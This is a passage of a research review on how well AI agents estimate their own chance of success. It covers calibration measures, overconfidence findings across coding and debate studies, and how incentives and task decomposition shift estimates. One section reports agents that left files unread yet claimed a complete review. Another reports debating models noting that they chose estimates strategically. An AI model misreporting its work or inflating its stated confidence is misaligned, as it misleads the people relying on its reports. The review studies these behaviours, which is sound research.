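# Whether incentives change AI systems' self-reported success probabilities

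## What a self-reported success probability is and how it is scored

A self-reported success probability is the number an AI system gives when asked how likely it is to complete a task correctly. For example, a programmer describes a bug in a login service to a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) and asks how likely the agent is to fix it. The agent answers 80% before touching the code. The programmer might use that figure to decide whether to delegate the bug, how closely to review the result, or whether to use a more expensive system instead.

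A single attempt can't show whether an estimate of 80% was right, because a success is also compatible with 60% or 99%. One check is to run the same task many times. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success, then gave them 32 independent attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. On one task, two models both answered 88%. GLM-5.2, a large model with openly available weights, solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, never solved it. Two models can therefore give the same estimate with very different accuracy. Another check, which takes less compute, is to pool all the different tasks that an agent rated at 80% and count how many succeeded.

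Many things besides the difficulty of the bug could change the agent's 80% estimate. It could depend on whether the agent has read the relevant file or only the bug report, and on whether it was asked if a patch is correct or what is wrong with it. Incentives could also change the estimate, such as a penalty for a wrong forecast, a payment for a working fix, or a rule that lets the agent start only if its estimate is high enough.

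### Before, during and after the attempt

A success estimate is a system's stated probability that it will complete, or has completed, a given task correctly. The system can give it before, during or after the attempt. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for estimates at all three stages on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually span several files. Before the attempt, the estimating agent had the task description and could read the code but not run it. During the attempt, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it received the record so far. Afterward, it received the finished patch. For one failed patch, meant to fix an error in an authentication service, the three estimates were 72%, 78% and 92%. Another agent, instructed to look for bugs, gave the same patch an 85% chance of being correct.

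In that experiment, one copy of the model did the work and a separate copy estimated its chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had the model do both in one conversation on long tasks, with a new estimate after every command the agent ran and a last one after it submitted. On short tasks, a model that reasons at length before replying could solve the problem in its hidden reasoning before giving an estimate that was meant to come first, so they set the hidden reasoning budget to zero.

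The idea grew out of work on factual questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defined P(IK), the "probability that I know", as the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, assessed before any specific answer is proposed. Its true value is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. The paper also defined P(True), the probability that a specific answer already proposed is correct. Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", which is the probability that an agent built on a given model completes a task, given the information available when the model is asked. To fix a bug, for example, an agent has to find the right file, make consistent edits and notice when something has broken, besides knowing the relevant facts.

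For estimates made midway through an attempt, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) defines the target as the chance that the whole attempt eventually succeeds, given everything so far. This can differ from the chance that the latest step was correct. Several next steps may lead to a working fix, so "correct step" often has no clear meaning. The paper also separates two skills that a single score would mix together, recognising which tasks are hard and recognising which attempts at the same task are going badly. Before the first action, all attempts at a task look the same, so an estimate made then can draw only on the ability to recognise hard tasks.

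### Forecasts, token probabilities and promises

An agent that gives an 80% chance of fixing a bug also does the fixing, so its effort affects the outcome, whereas a weather forecaster has no effect on the rain. In principle, the agent could make a forecast of 0% come true by submitting an empty patch. It is also hard to verify that the estimate is about this particular system, as it is supposed to be. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a model trained to predict whether its own answers are correct might only have learned how hard questions are in general. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting whether its own answers were correct than whether the other's were, so the models had probably learned more than general difficulty.

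Language models also assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step. These probabilities express uncertainty over wording, so they don't serve as success estimates, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. If a true claim has twenty good phrasings, each may have a low probability. A model's stated confidence also reflects more than its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that the internal states of Google's Gemma 3 27B explained substantial variation in its stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explained. Token probabilities can still predict success better than stated confidence does. For the small model that Hathidara used, before any training on confidence, average uncertainty over tokens was the better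 predictor in all three test environments.

An estimate also differs from a promise. An agent that says 80% and then fails has broken no commitment, because 80% predicts two failures in ten. A sales pitch is judged by whether it wins the work. In practice, a stated probability may be part estimate, part promise and part sales pitch. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to show each answer to a user or withhold it. Four models without hidden reasoning rated their confidence in verbal categories on two question sets. In all eight combinations of model and question set, the ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. A model that withholds answers below some confidence level could produce this pattern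 from honest estimates, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision, but its link to correctness fell to near chance. The questions were short, and it's unclear how far the finding carries over to long tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that a stated number is purely an estimate.

### Ten invented tasks

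To illustrate the standard measures, suppose the coding agent estimates its probability of fixing each of ten bugs and then attempts all of them.

| Task | Success estimate | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | success | 0.04 |
| 2 | 80% | success | 0.04 |
| 3 | 80% | failure | 0.64 |
| 4 | 80% | success | 0.04 |
| 5 | 80% | failure | 0.64 |
| 6 | 40% | failure | 0.16 |
| 7 | 40% | success | 0.36 |
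| 8 | 40% | failure | 0.16 |
| 9 | 40% | failure | 0.16 |
| 10 | 40% | failure | 0.16 |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. This agent is not calibrated, because it succeeded on only 60% of the tasks it rated at 80% (three of five) and 20% of those it rated at 40% (one of five). A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the analyst sorts the estimates into bins, finds the absolute difference between the average estimate and the success rate in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases. This agent's ECE is 20 percentage points. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the result depends on how many bins the analyst chooses.

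*Overconfidence* is the mean estimate minus the actual success rate. Here it is 60% minus 40%, or 20 points, which equals the ECE because every error is in the same direction. If the agent's estimates had been 20 points too high on half the tasks and 20 points too low on the rest, overconfidence would be zero but ECE would still be 20 points. AI systems' estimates are usually too high.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so it depends only on the order of the estimates. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect sorting. The ten tasks contain four successes and six failures, which make 24 pairs. The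 success has the higher estimate in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

The *Brier score* is the average of the last column, which is 0.24 here. Lower is better. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually believes. An agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

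Now compare the agent's actual estimates with two alternatives, for the same ten results.

| Estimates | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 40%, as stated | 20 points | 20 points | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 40% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Each estimate lowered by 20 points | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The agent that always answers 40%, the overall success rate or *base rate*, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing tasks. A programmer with time for only five bugs would have to pick at random and could expect two successes. Picking the five with the highest original estimates yields three, even though those estimates are all too high. *Calibeating* (2022) makes the same point with two calibrated weather forecasters, one with a Brier score of 0 and the other with a score of 0.25.

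It may look odd that the first two rows have the same Brier score. The score combines several quantities, which the derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) separates. Sort the $N$ tasks into groups that share the same estimate. Let $e_g$ be the estimate in group $g$, $s_g$ the success rate there, $n_g$ the number of tasks in the group, and $b$ the base rate. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_g n_g (e_g - s_g)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_g n_g (s_g - b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

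The first term penalises poor calibration, the second rewards separating tasks with different success rates, and the third depends only on the base rate. The original estimates give 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.24 and the constant gives 0 − 0 + 0.24, so both score 0.24. The benefit of the agent's sorting exactly cancels the penalty for its inflated numbers. Because of the third term, Brier scores from task sets with different base rates aren't directly comparable. For example, a constant estimate of 25% on questions with a 25% success rate scores 0.1875 without distinguishing between any of them.

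Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on multiplication and division. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.155 (lower is better). Using a single fixed number for every question, chosen in advance on the training problems, scored slightly better, at 0.153, and was also better calibrated. On a second test, with questions that allow several correct answers, the stated confidence scored clearly better, at 0.220 compared with 0.341 for the fixed number.

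In the last row of the table, every estimate is 20 points lower. This makes calibration perfect and improves the Brier score, but it doesn't change how the estimates rank the tasks. The programmer could have subtracted the 20 points using a log of past results, without asking the agent anything. Kaddour and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they told reviewing agents to search for bugs before giving an after-the-fact estimate. With GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by 0.11 on patches that worked and 0.12 on patches that failed. ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30, while AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. With Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, estimates fell more on failing patches, which would be a gain in information, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant. An incentive that makes a system uniformly more cautious could also look like better self-knowledge if a study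 reports only calibration.

### Three incentives and two ways to apply them

An *accuracy reward* depends on how close the stated probability is to the outcome. The Brier score can serve as one because its penalty is smaller when the stated probability is closer to the outcome.

A *success reward* depends on whether the task gets done, whatever number the system stated. A fee for each working patch is an example.

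An *approval reward* depends on the stated number itself. If the agent may start work only when its estimate exceeds 75%, reporting 80% instead of 70% earns the reward before anyone knows how the work turns out.

Any of these incentives can be a *prompt incentive*, a reward or penalty that the model only reads about, with no change to its parameters. It can also be a *training incentive*, a reward that changes the parameters during reinforcement learning, making higher-reward outputs more likely. Hathidara used an accuracy reward in training that scored the confidence at each step against the final outcome.

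Some studies include incentives in their prompts even though they don't set out to study them. Barkan and colleagues used a different incentive in each of their three experiments. One prompt warned that failure after a prediction of success would be very costly. Another offered $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. The third stated that the accuracy of the estimates, not success at the task, was being evaluated. Success probabilities reported under any of these prompts aren't quite equivalent to those reported with nothing at stake.

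Suppose an incentive closes the gap between the agent's stated 80% probability of success and its 60% success rate. The agent may have stated a lower number, or it may have worked more carefully and succeeded more often. It may also have declined bugs it would have failed to fix, which changes the tasks being averaged. Telling these apart requires separate records of what the agent states, what it does and how often it succeeds.

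Does splitting a bug fix into parts and combining the estimates for each make the overall estimate more accurate, or only lower? Does describing a reward in a prompt change the stated probability, and does the same reward have a larger effect in training? Do rewards for success or approval inflate the probability? When errors are penalized, does the system act on the estimate it gave? Do people who are paid for accuracy judge their own chances better?

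## How accurate AI systems' estimates are without a stated reward

Most AI systems overestimate their chance of success. In the studies that give figures, the average estimate made before an attempt exceeded the success rate by 13 to 77 percentage points. Most models still gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they went on to complete than to those they failed. These studies attached no real reward to the estimates, although a few of their prompts mention stakes.

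### Before the attempt

In their plainest prompt, Suvarna and colleagues showed the model a command-line task and asked for the probability of completing it, without mentioning any stakes. Each model gave five estimates per task, and the researchers compared the average with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. The tasks came from two benchmarks, OpenThoughts-TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). They tested GLM-5.2, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks.

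| Model | TBLite: success rate | TBLite: overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

The models did give lower estimates on harder tasks. Tmax-9B's success rate was about 24 points lower on the harder benchmark, and its average estimate was about 22 points lower. The models adjusted by nearly the right amount, but their estimates were too high on both benchmarks. Some individual estimates were also good. On the mlflow-register task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 18% chance of success and solved it once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and solved it 29 times.

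On TBLite, the Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had instead stated its own overall success rate for every task, the scores would have been about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. All three therefore did worse than a constant that a user could calculate from past results, though GLM-5.2 did only slightly worse.

Barkan and colleagues also found overconfidence on shorter tasks. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on each of the 1,140 Python problems in BigCodeBench, and separately had them write the code. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they could solve from those they couldn't, as measured by AUROC. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at making this distinction, but the Llama and GPT models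 showed no such trend. Most Claude models were worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

The prompt used for this baseline warned that failure would be costly, so the baseline isn't entirely free of incentives. The researchers didn't test the prompt without the warning, so its effect is unknown. The warning may have lowered the estimates, in which case the models would have been even more overconfident without it, or it may have had no effect.

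Few studies cover models released since mid-2026. The most recent, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model listed 100 conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. It then worked on them for almost three weeks, with web search and parallel copies of itself. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's estimates for these averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). The proof-checking program Lean checked the proofs, although some took geometric facts as assumptions.

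The model's estimates were much better at ranking problems by its chance of solving them than at predicting how often it would succeed. AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. The Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. A mathematician could reasonably use these estimates to choose a problem, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

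Part of the gap may arise because the list includes only problems the model rated above 50%. Even if a model's estimates are too high as often as they are too low, such a list keeps many of the overestimates and drops many of the underestimates, so the model looks overconfident. This selection seems unlikely to produce a 51-point gap by itself, but it means the figure isn't comparable with one from a fixed set of tasks. The ranking result is also less certain than it looks, because the nine successes weren't independent. One argument settled two linked problems, and another settled three.

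### During the attempt

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's estimates to improve as it read the code and ran tests, because it would have more information than the bug report alone provides. They ran five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They used the prompt that prioritized accurate estimates over success and collected an estimate after each of up to 70 commands.

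All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. They quickly became confident on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first separated those tasks from the rest, but their confidence on tasks they would fail slowly caught up. For several of them, AUROC recovered when the researchers asked for a final estimate after submission. After the attempt, only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better than they had after the first command. Models that reasoned at length before replying did no better than the others, and some did worse.

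Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model make the estimates and found that midway estimates moved in the opposite direction. The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
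| After 50% of the steps | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the attempt | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the attempt, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

As the work went on, the estimates fell for all three models, and Claude's ended up below its actual success rate. This made the estimates less overconfident, but the declines had little to do with which attempts were failing. Average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), so stopping the runs with the steepest declines would have tended to stop a larger share of the successful attempts than of the failed ones. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64,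 but with only 22 successes this could easily be noise.

The estimates rose again after the attempt ended, from 17% to 61% for Claude. The midway estimator had read a record of the work in progress, including false starts, with instructions to consider signs of confusion, while the later estimator saw a finished patch. The estimates may therefore depend more on what the estimator saw than on how far the work had progressed. This could also explain why the results conflict with those of Barkan and colleagues, whose agents rated their own work within the same conversation. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so neither establishes the cause.

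Other evidence suggests that failure is hard to detect partway through a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested established measures of uncertainty on long research tasks, using five models and three benchmarks. These measures need not be stated probabilities. On average, they barely predicted failure until the agent was 80–90% of the way through, then improved sharply at completion. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so early uncertainty may have been about a line that no longer mattered.

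Hathidara tested a small agent with no confidence training on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Across all steps, the agent's stated confidence distinguished easy tasks from hard ones well (AUROC 0.88) but was much worse at predicting which attempts at the same task would succeed (0.65). The number of steps an attempt had taken was a better predictor of its success (0.75). An agent's midway estimates can therefore look informative across a benchmark but be a poor guide to whether a particular run is going wrong.

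### After the attempt

Kaddour and colleagues found no sign that models judge a finished patch more easily than one they haven't written yet. Estimates made after the attempt averaged 73%, 77% and 61%, against success rates of 35%, 22% and 27%. Overestimates were also far more common than underestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failing patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for working patches were below 30%.

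All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after it. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. When the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimate before the attempt was 45%, with a correct warning that the agent might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After the estimator read a tidy patch, the estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed.

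The results don't establish that AUROC generally falls after the attempt. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Each model's two intervals overlap heavily, and all four include 0.5, so the experiment can't rule out that either model's estimates were no better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures at either stage. The models' overconfidence, however, is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

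The instruction to look for bugs lowered average overconfidence by 13 to 15 points, and sometimes the reviewer found a real fault. For example, one patch that failed was a one-line change to a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

The bug-finding instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates almost equally for working and failing patches. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's estimates by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 16 and 8. Chance alone could plausibly explain these differences (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so they don't establish that the instruction helped either model tell failing patches from working ones. With the instruction, AUROC was 0.57 for Gemini (interval 0.43 to 0.70) and 0.64 for Claude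 (interval 0.51 to 0.76). The instruction also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the researchers also tried Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated estimates to observed success rates. It needed no second review and reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. A low calibration error is limited evidence of accuracy, because stating the base rate for every patch would reduce the error to zero. No model had a Brier score better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, whether it gave its estimate before or after the attempt, and with or without the bug-finding prompt. The closest was Claude Opus 4.5 with the bug-finding prompt, at 0.26.

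Discrimination was stronger in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which had four models state their confidence after finishing software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.83. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps and a failed run can look successful, the average was 0.72. A method that used stored past experience reached 0.86 on AppWorld, so the models' own statements left out information that was available elsewhere. The higher scores on SWE-bench Verified might be due to the tasks as much as the models, since easy and hard tasks are easier to tell apart when difficulty varies widely.

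Some newer models overrate their work, while others underrate it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from scratch and then score their own work from 0 to 100. They compared these ratings with scores on hidden tests. The experiments were preliminary, and the agents estimated quality rather than the probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, with several self-ratings in the mid-90s for programs that scored below 50% on the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

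However, Opus 5 may not be more modest than the others. Its programs averaged 96.8% on the tests, compared with 82.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A score as high as Opus 5's leaves almost no room to overestimate, and even a small allowance for hidden mistakes makes the estimate too low. When Opus 5 did badly on one program, its estimate was as wrong as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both models gave themselves around 70%, and their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

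The same model's estimates can be much more accurate on one kind of task than on another. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests confidence in answers to questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.14 and a Brier score of 0.15. Its scores were worse, at 0.37 and 0.36, when it reviewed patches for Kaddour and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on the questions, with a calibration error of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.10. A model that is well calibrated on questions may therefore still give inaccurate estimates for long coding tasks.

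### Debates that both sides expect to win

Measuring overconfidence usually requires knowing the right answer, but a debate with one winner avoids this because the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates on policy questions among ten models that have since been superseded. Each debate had three rounds. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. The researchers instructed it to treat the number as a bet in dollars, although no money was at stake.

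The debaters' average estimate of their chance of winning should have been 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with an estimate of 75% or more. Neither side had seen the other's latest speech, so two careful debaters could occasionally both believe they were ahead, but this can't justify an average above 50% over many debates.

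An advantage for one side, from a stronger model or an easier position, should lower the other side's estimate by the same amount, so it can't explain why the average estimate was above 50%. The opposition may have had such an advantage, since the AI judges favoured it about 70% of the time, but the judges were unreliable and often disagreed. The researchers also had models debate identical copies of themselves, after telling them that the opponent was equally capable. The average still rose from 64.1% to 75.2% during the debate. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average began at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%.

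Asking the models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise to about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. Like the bug-finding prompt, this instruction changed the estimates without offering a reward. A study of incentives therefore has to keep the rest of the prompt's wording fixed. If a prompt announces a penalty and also tells the model to consider how it might fail, researchers can't tell which of the two lowered the estimate.

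### Why overconfidence doesn't show a motive

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence exceeded the success rate with all three methods tested. The paper suggests that an agent already committed to an action "has an incentive to justify rather than critique it". This explanation is an interpretation, since the experiment measured the gap between confidence and success and not the incentive.

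Ordinary error could produce the same gap. A coding agent that misses an edge case while writing a patch may well miss it again when reviewing the patch, and so see no reason for doubt. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes overconfidence to rating a finished answer as a whole instead of checking the claims it depends on. Prasad and Nguyen point to training, citing earlier research that found that training on human preferences makes models express more certainty and that training data contains more successes than failures. A model could learn to give high estimates this way even if they serve no purpose in the task at hand.

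An AI system may also be stating a default number. When Hathidara had the small agent always choose its most likely output, it stated exactly 50% before the first step on each of 64 tasks. That agent succeeded on only about a fifth of its attempts, so 50% was a large overestimate, but on easy tasks the same default would have looked like underconfidence.

To show that a motive affects estimates, an experiment would have to change what a system stands to gain while keeping the task and information the same. Two of the experiments come close. Kaddour and colleagues checked on 25 tasks whether models favoured their own work. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74% chance of working and Gemini's 51%. This could be favouritism, but GPT's patches were also more likely to work. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. It was even more overconfident about GPT's patches than about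 its own, which favouritism can't explain.

If the models in the debates were inflating their estimates to intimidate their opponents, the estimates should have been higher when opponents could see them. When identical copies of a model debated each other, the average opening estimate was 64.1% in private and 63.5% in public, which isn't a significant difference. Some models wrote in their private notes that they were choosing a number strategically. When the notes contained an estimate, the stated estimate was higher about 15% of the time, whether it was private or public.

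Even a false statement about finished work doesn't reveal a motive. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and checked which files they opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final response either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. The agent's command record contradicts a claim of complete review, so that claim is a clearer failure than an overly high forecast. The paper makes no inference about intent, since an agent that lost track of what it read could make the same claim as one that is covering up.

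## Why splitting a task into parts can change its probability

An agent's success estimate can change even when nobody offers it a reward. Suppose the programmer with the login bug, instead of asking for a single number, lists ten steps, from reproducing the error to passing the last test, asks the agent for the probability of each, and multiplies the answers. This method, called decomposition, estimates the parts of a task separately and combines them into one probability. The agent has the same information and stakes either way, so the result should be the same. In practice it can be far lower, or far higher with a different kind of list.

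### The chain rule

The chain rule gives the probability that a series of steps $A_1, \dots, A_n$ all succeed:

$$P(A_1, \dots, A_n) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

The term $P(A_2 \mid A_1)$ is the probability that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 has succeeded. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so a coherent forecaster (one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability) gets the same answer whether it estimates the whole task directly or multiplies its estimates for the steps. If the agent gives the whole fix 60% but its estimates for the ten steps multiply to 20%, its estimates are inconsistent. At least one of the eleven numbers has to change, but the rule doesn't determine which one.

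Small errors in the steps' estimated probabilities greatly change their product. Suppose each step truly has a 0.95 chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Estimate for each step | Product of ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 (true value) | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a task has ten steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success, rating every step at 0.89 roughly halves the overall estimate, from 0.60 to 0.31. Errors this size are hard to detect from a record of past work, because 20 attempts at one step would produce an average of 19 successes at 0.95 and 17 at 0.85. Errors in both directions do much less harm than errors in the same direction at every step, because they largely cancel out. Rating five steps at 0.99 and five at 0.91, for example, gives an overall estimate of 0.59.

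The programmer could instead ask for ten ways the fix might fail. Suppose the agent counts each failure once, under its main cause, and each cause truly has a 4% chance. These probabilities add up to 40%, which again leaves a 60% chance of success. If the agent rates each cause at 7%, its estimate of success falls to 30%. If it rates each at 1%, the estimate rises to 90%.

An agent that avoids probabilities near 0 and 1 will underestimate its chance of success if it lists the steps a task requires, because it rates each likely step too low and success needs all of them. Listing rare causes of failure also lowers the estimate, since the agent rates each cause too high and any one of them is enough to fail. A list of ten alternative ways to succeed would instead raise the estimate.

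### Conditional estimates and shared causes

An agent that multiplies step probabilities to estimate the whole task's probability needs to use conditional ones. For step 7, this is the chance of success given that steps 1 to 6 succeeded, which can be very different from the chance across all attempts. The gap is widest when the same factor affects whether the steps succeed.

Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of correctly understanding how the login service works. If it does, each step has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others. If it doesn't, each step has a 60% chance. The unconditional probability that any given step succeeds is therefore 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.60, or about 0.83, and multiplying this figure across ten steps gives 0.16. The true probability that all ten succeed is 0.6 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.60¹⁰, or about 0.55. The product is too low because each step's probability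 should be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. That probability rises from 0.83 for the first step to 0.88 for the second and 0.99 for the tenth, because an agent that has completed nine steps almost certainly understands the service. If steps instead compete for a fixed budget of commands, early success may leave fewer commands for later steps, and the unconditional product can then be too high.

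A forecaster who gives conditional probabilities before starting a task has to imagine having already succeeded at the earlier parts, and people do this poorly. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked students about the 1992 US presidential election. Twenty students saw whether Bill Clinton had won or lost one state, then estimated the chance of the same result in a second. Another 20 only supposed the first result, and 20 more estimated the chance for the second state without hearing about any other. Estimates averaged 0.64 for those who learned the first result, 0.53 for those who supposed it and 0.51 for those with no information, so supposing the result had almost no effect. The students who learned it were also more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.18 against 0.25 for those who supposed it.

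In two experiments with small groups, students also estimated probabilities more accurately after learning a fact than after only supposing it. They saw a deck of cards, each with an animal and a colour, and then estimated the probability of one of these features for a card drawn from the deck. Those who had seen the card's other feature missed the true probability by an average of 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second, compared with 0.16 and 0.21 for those who only supposed it. An agent with the same weakness would keep its estimate for step 7 close to the unconditional probability, so in the login example the product of its estimates would be much too low.

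### Support theory and the noise account

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation for inflated lists in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description $H$ has a degree of support $s(H)$, which reflects the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. Its judged probability is its share of the total support for it and its alternative $\bar{H}$:

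$$\text{judged probability of } H = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(\bar{H})}$$

Naming an event's components, or *unpacking* it, generally raises its support. "The patch fails because of a missed file, a broken test or anything else" should therefore seem more probable than "the patch fails", although both describe the same event. Unpacking the alternative makes the original event seem less probable, so listing reasons for failure should lower the estimate of success.

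In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory by giving 59 hospital physicians the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and their estimates for "none of the above" averaged 50%. The others had a longer list that also named three of the diagnoses covered by that "none of the above", including appendicitis. Their average estimates for those three and the remaining "none of the above" added up to 69%. The average estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

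That result could come from memory, since the longer list may have reminded physicians of illnesses they had overlooked. In a second experiment, which left less to remember, the researchers asked 52 expert physicians about a heart attack patient, with each physician judging just one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. Exactly one of these must happen, but the four averages add up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether the patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. The physicians had therefore given too little weight to the outcomes their question didn't name, rather than simply exaggerating whatever it mentioned.

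Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that random error can produce the same pattern without any special effect of descriptions. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by counting how often it occurred among remembered episodes. On each episode there is a small chance $d$ of misreading whether the event happened. If the true probability is $p$, the average estimate is

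$$p(1-d) + (1-p)d = p + d - 2dp$$

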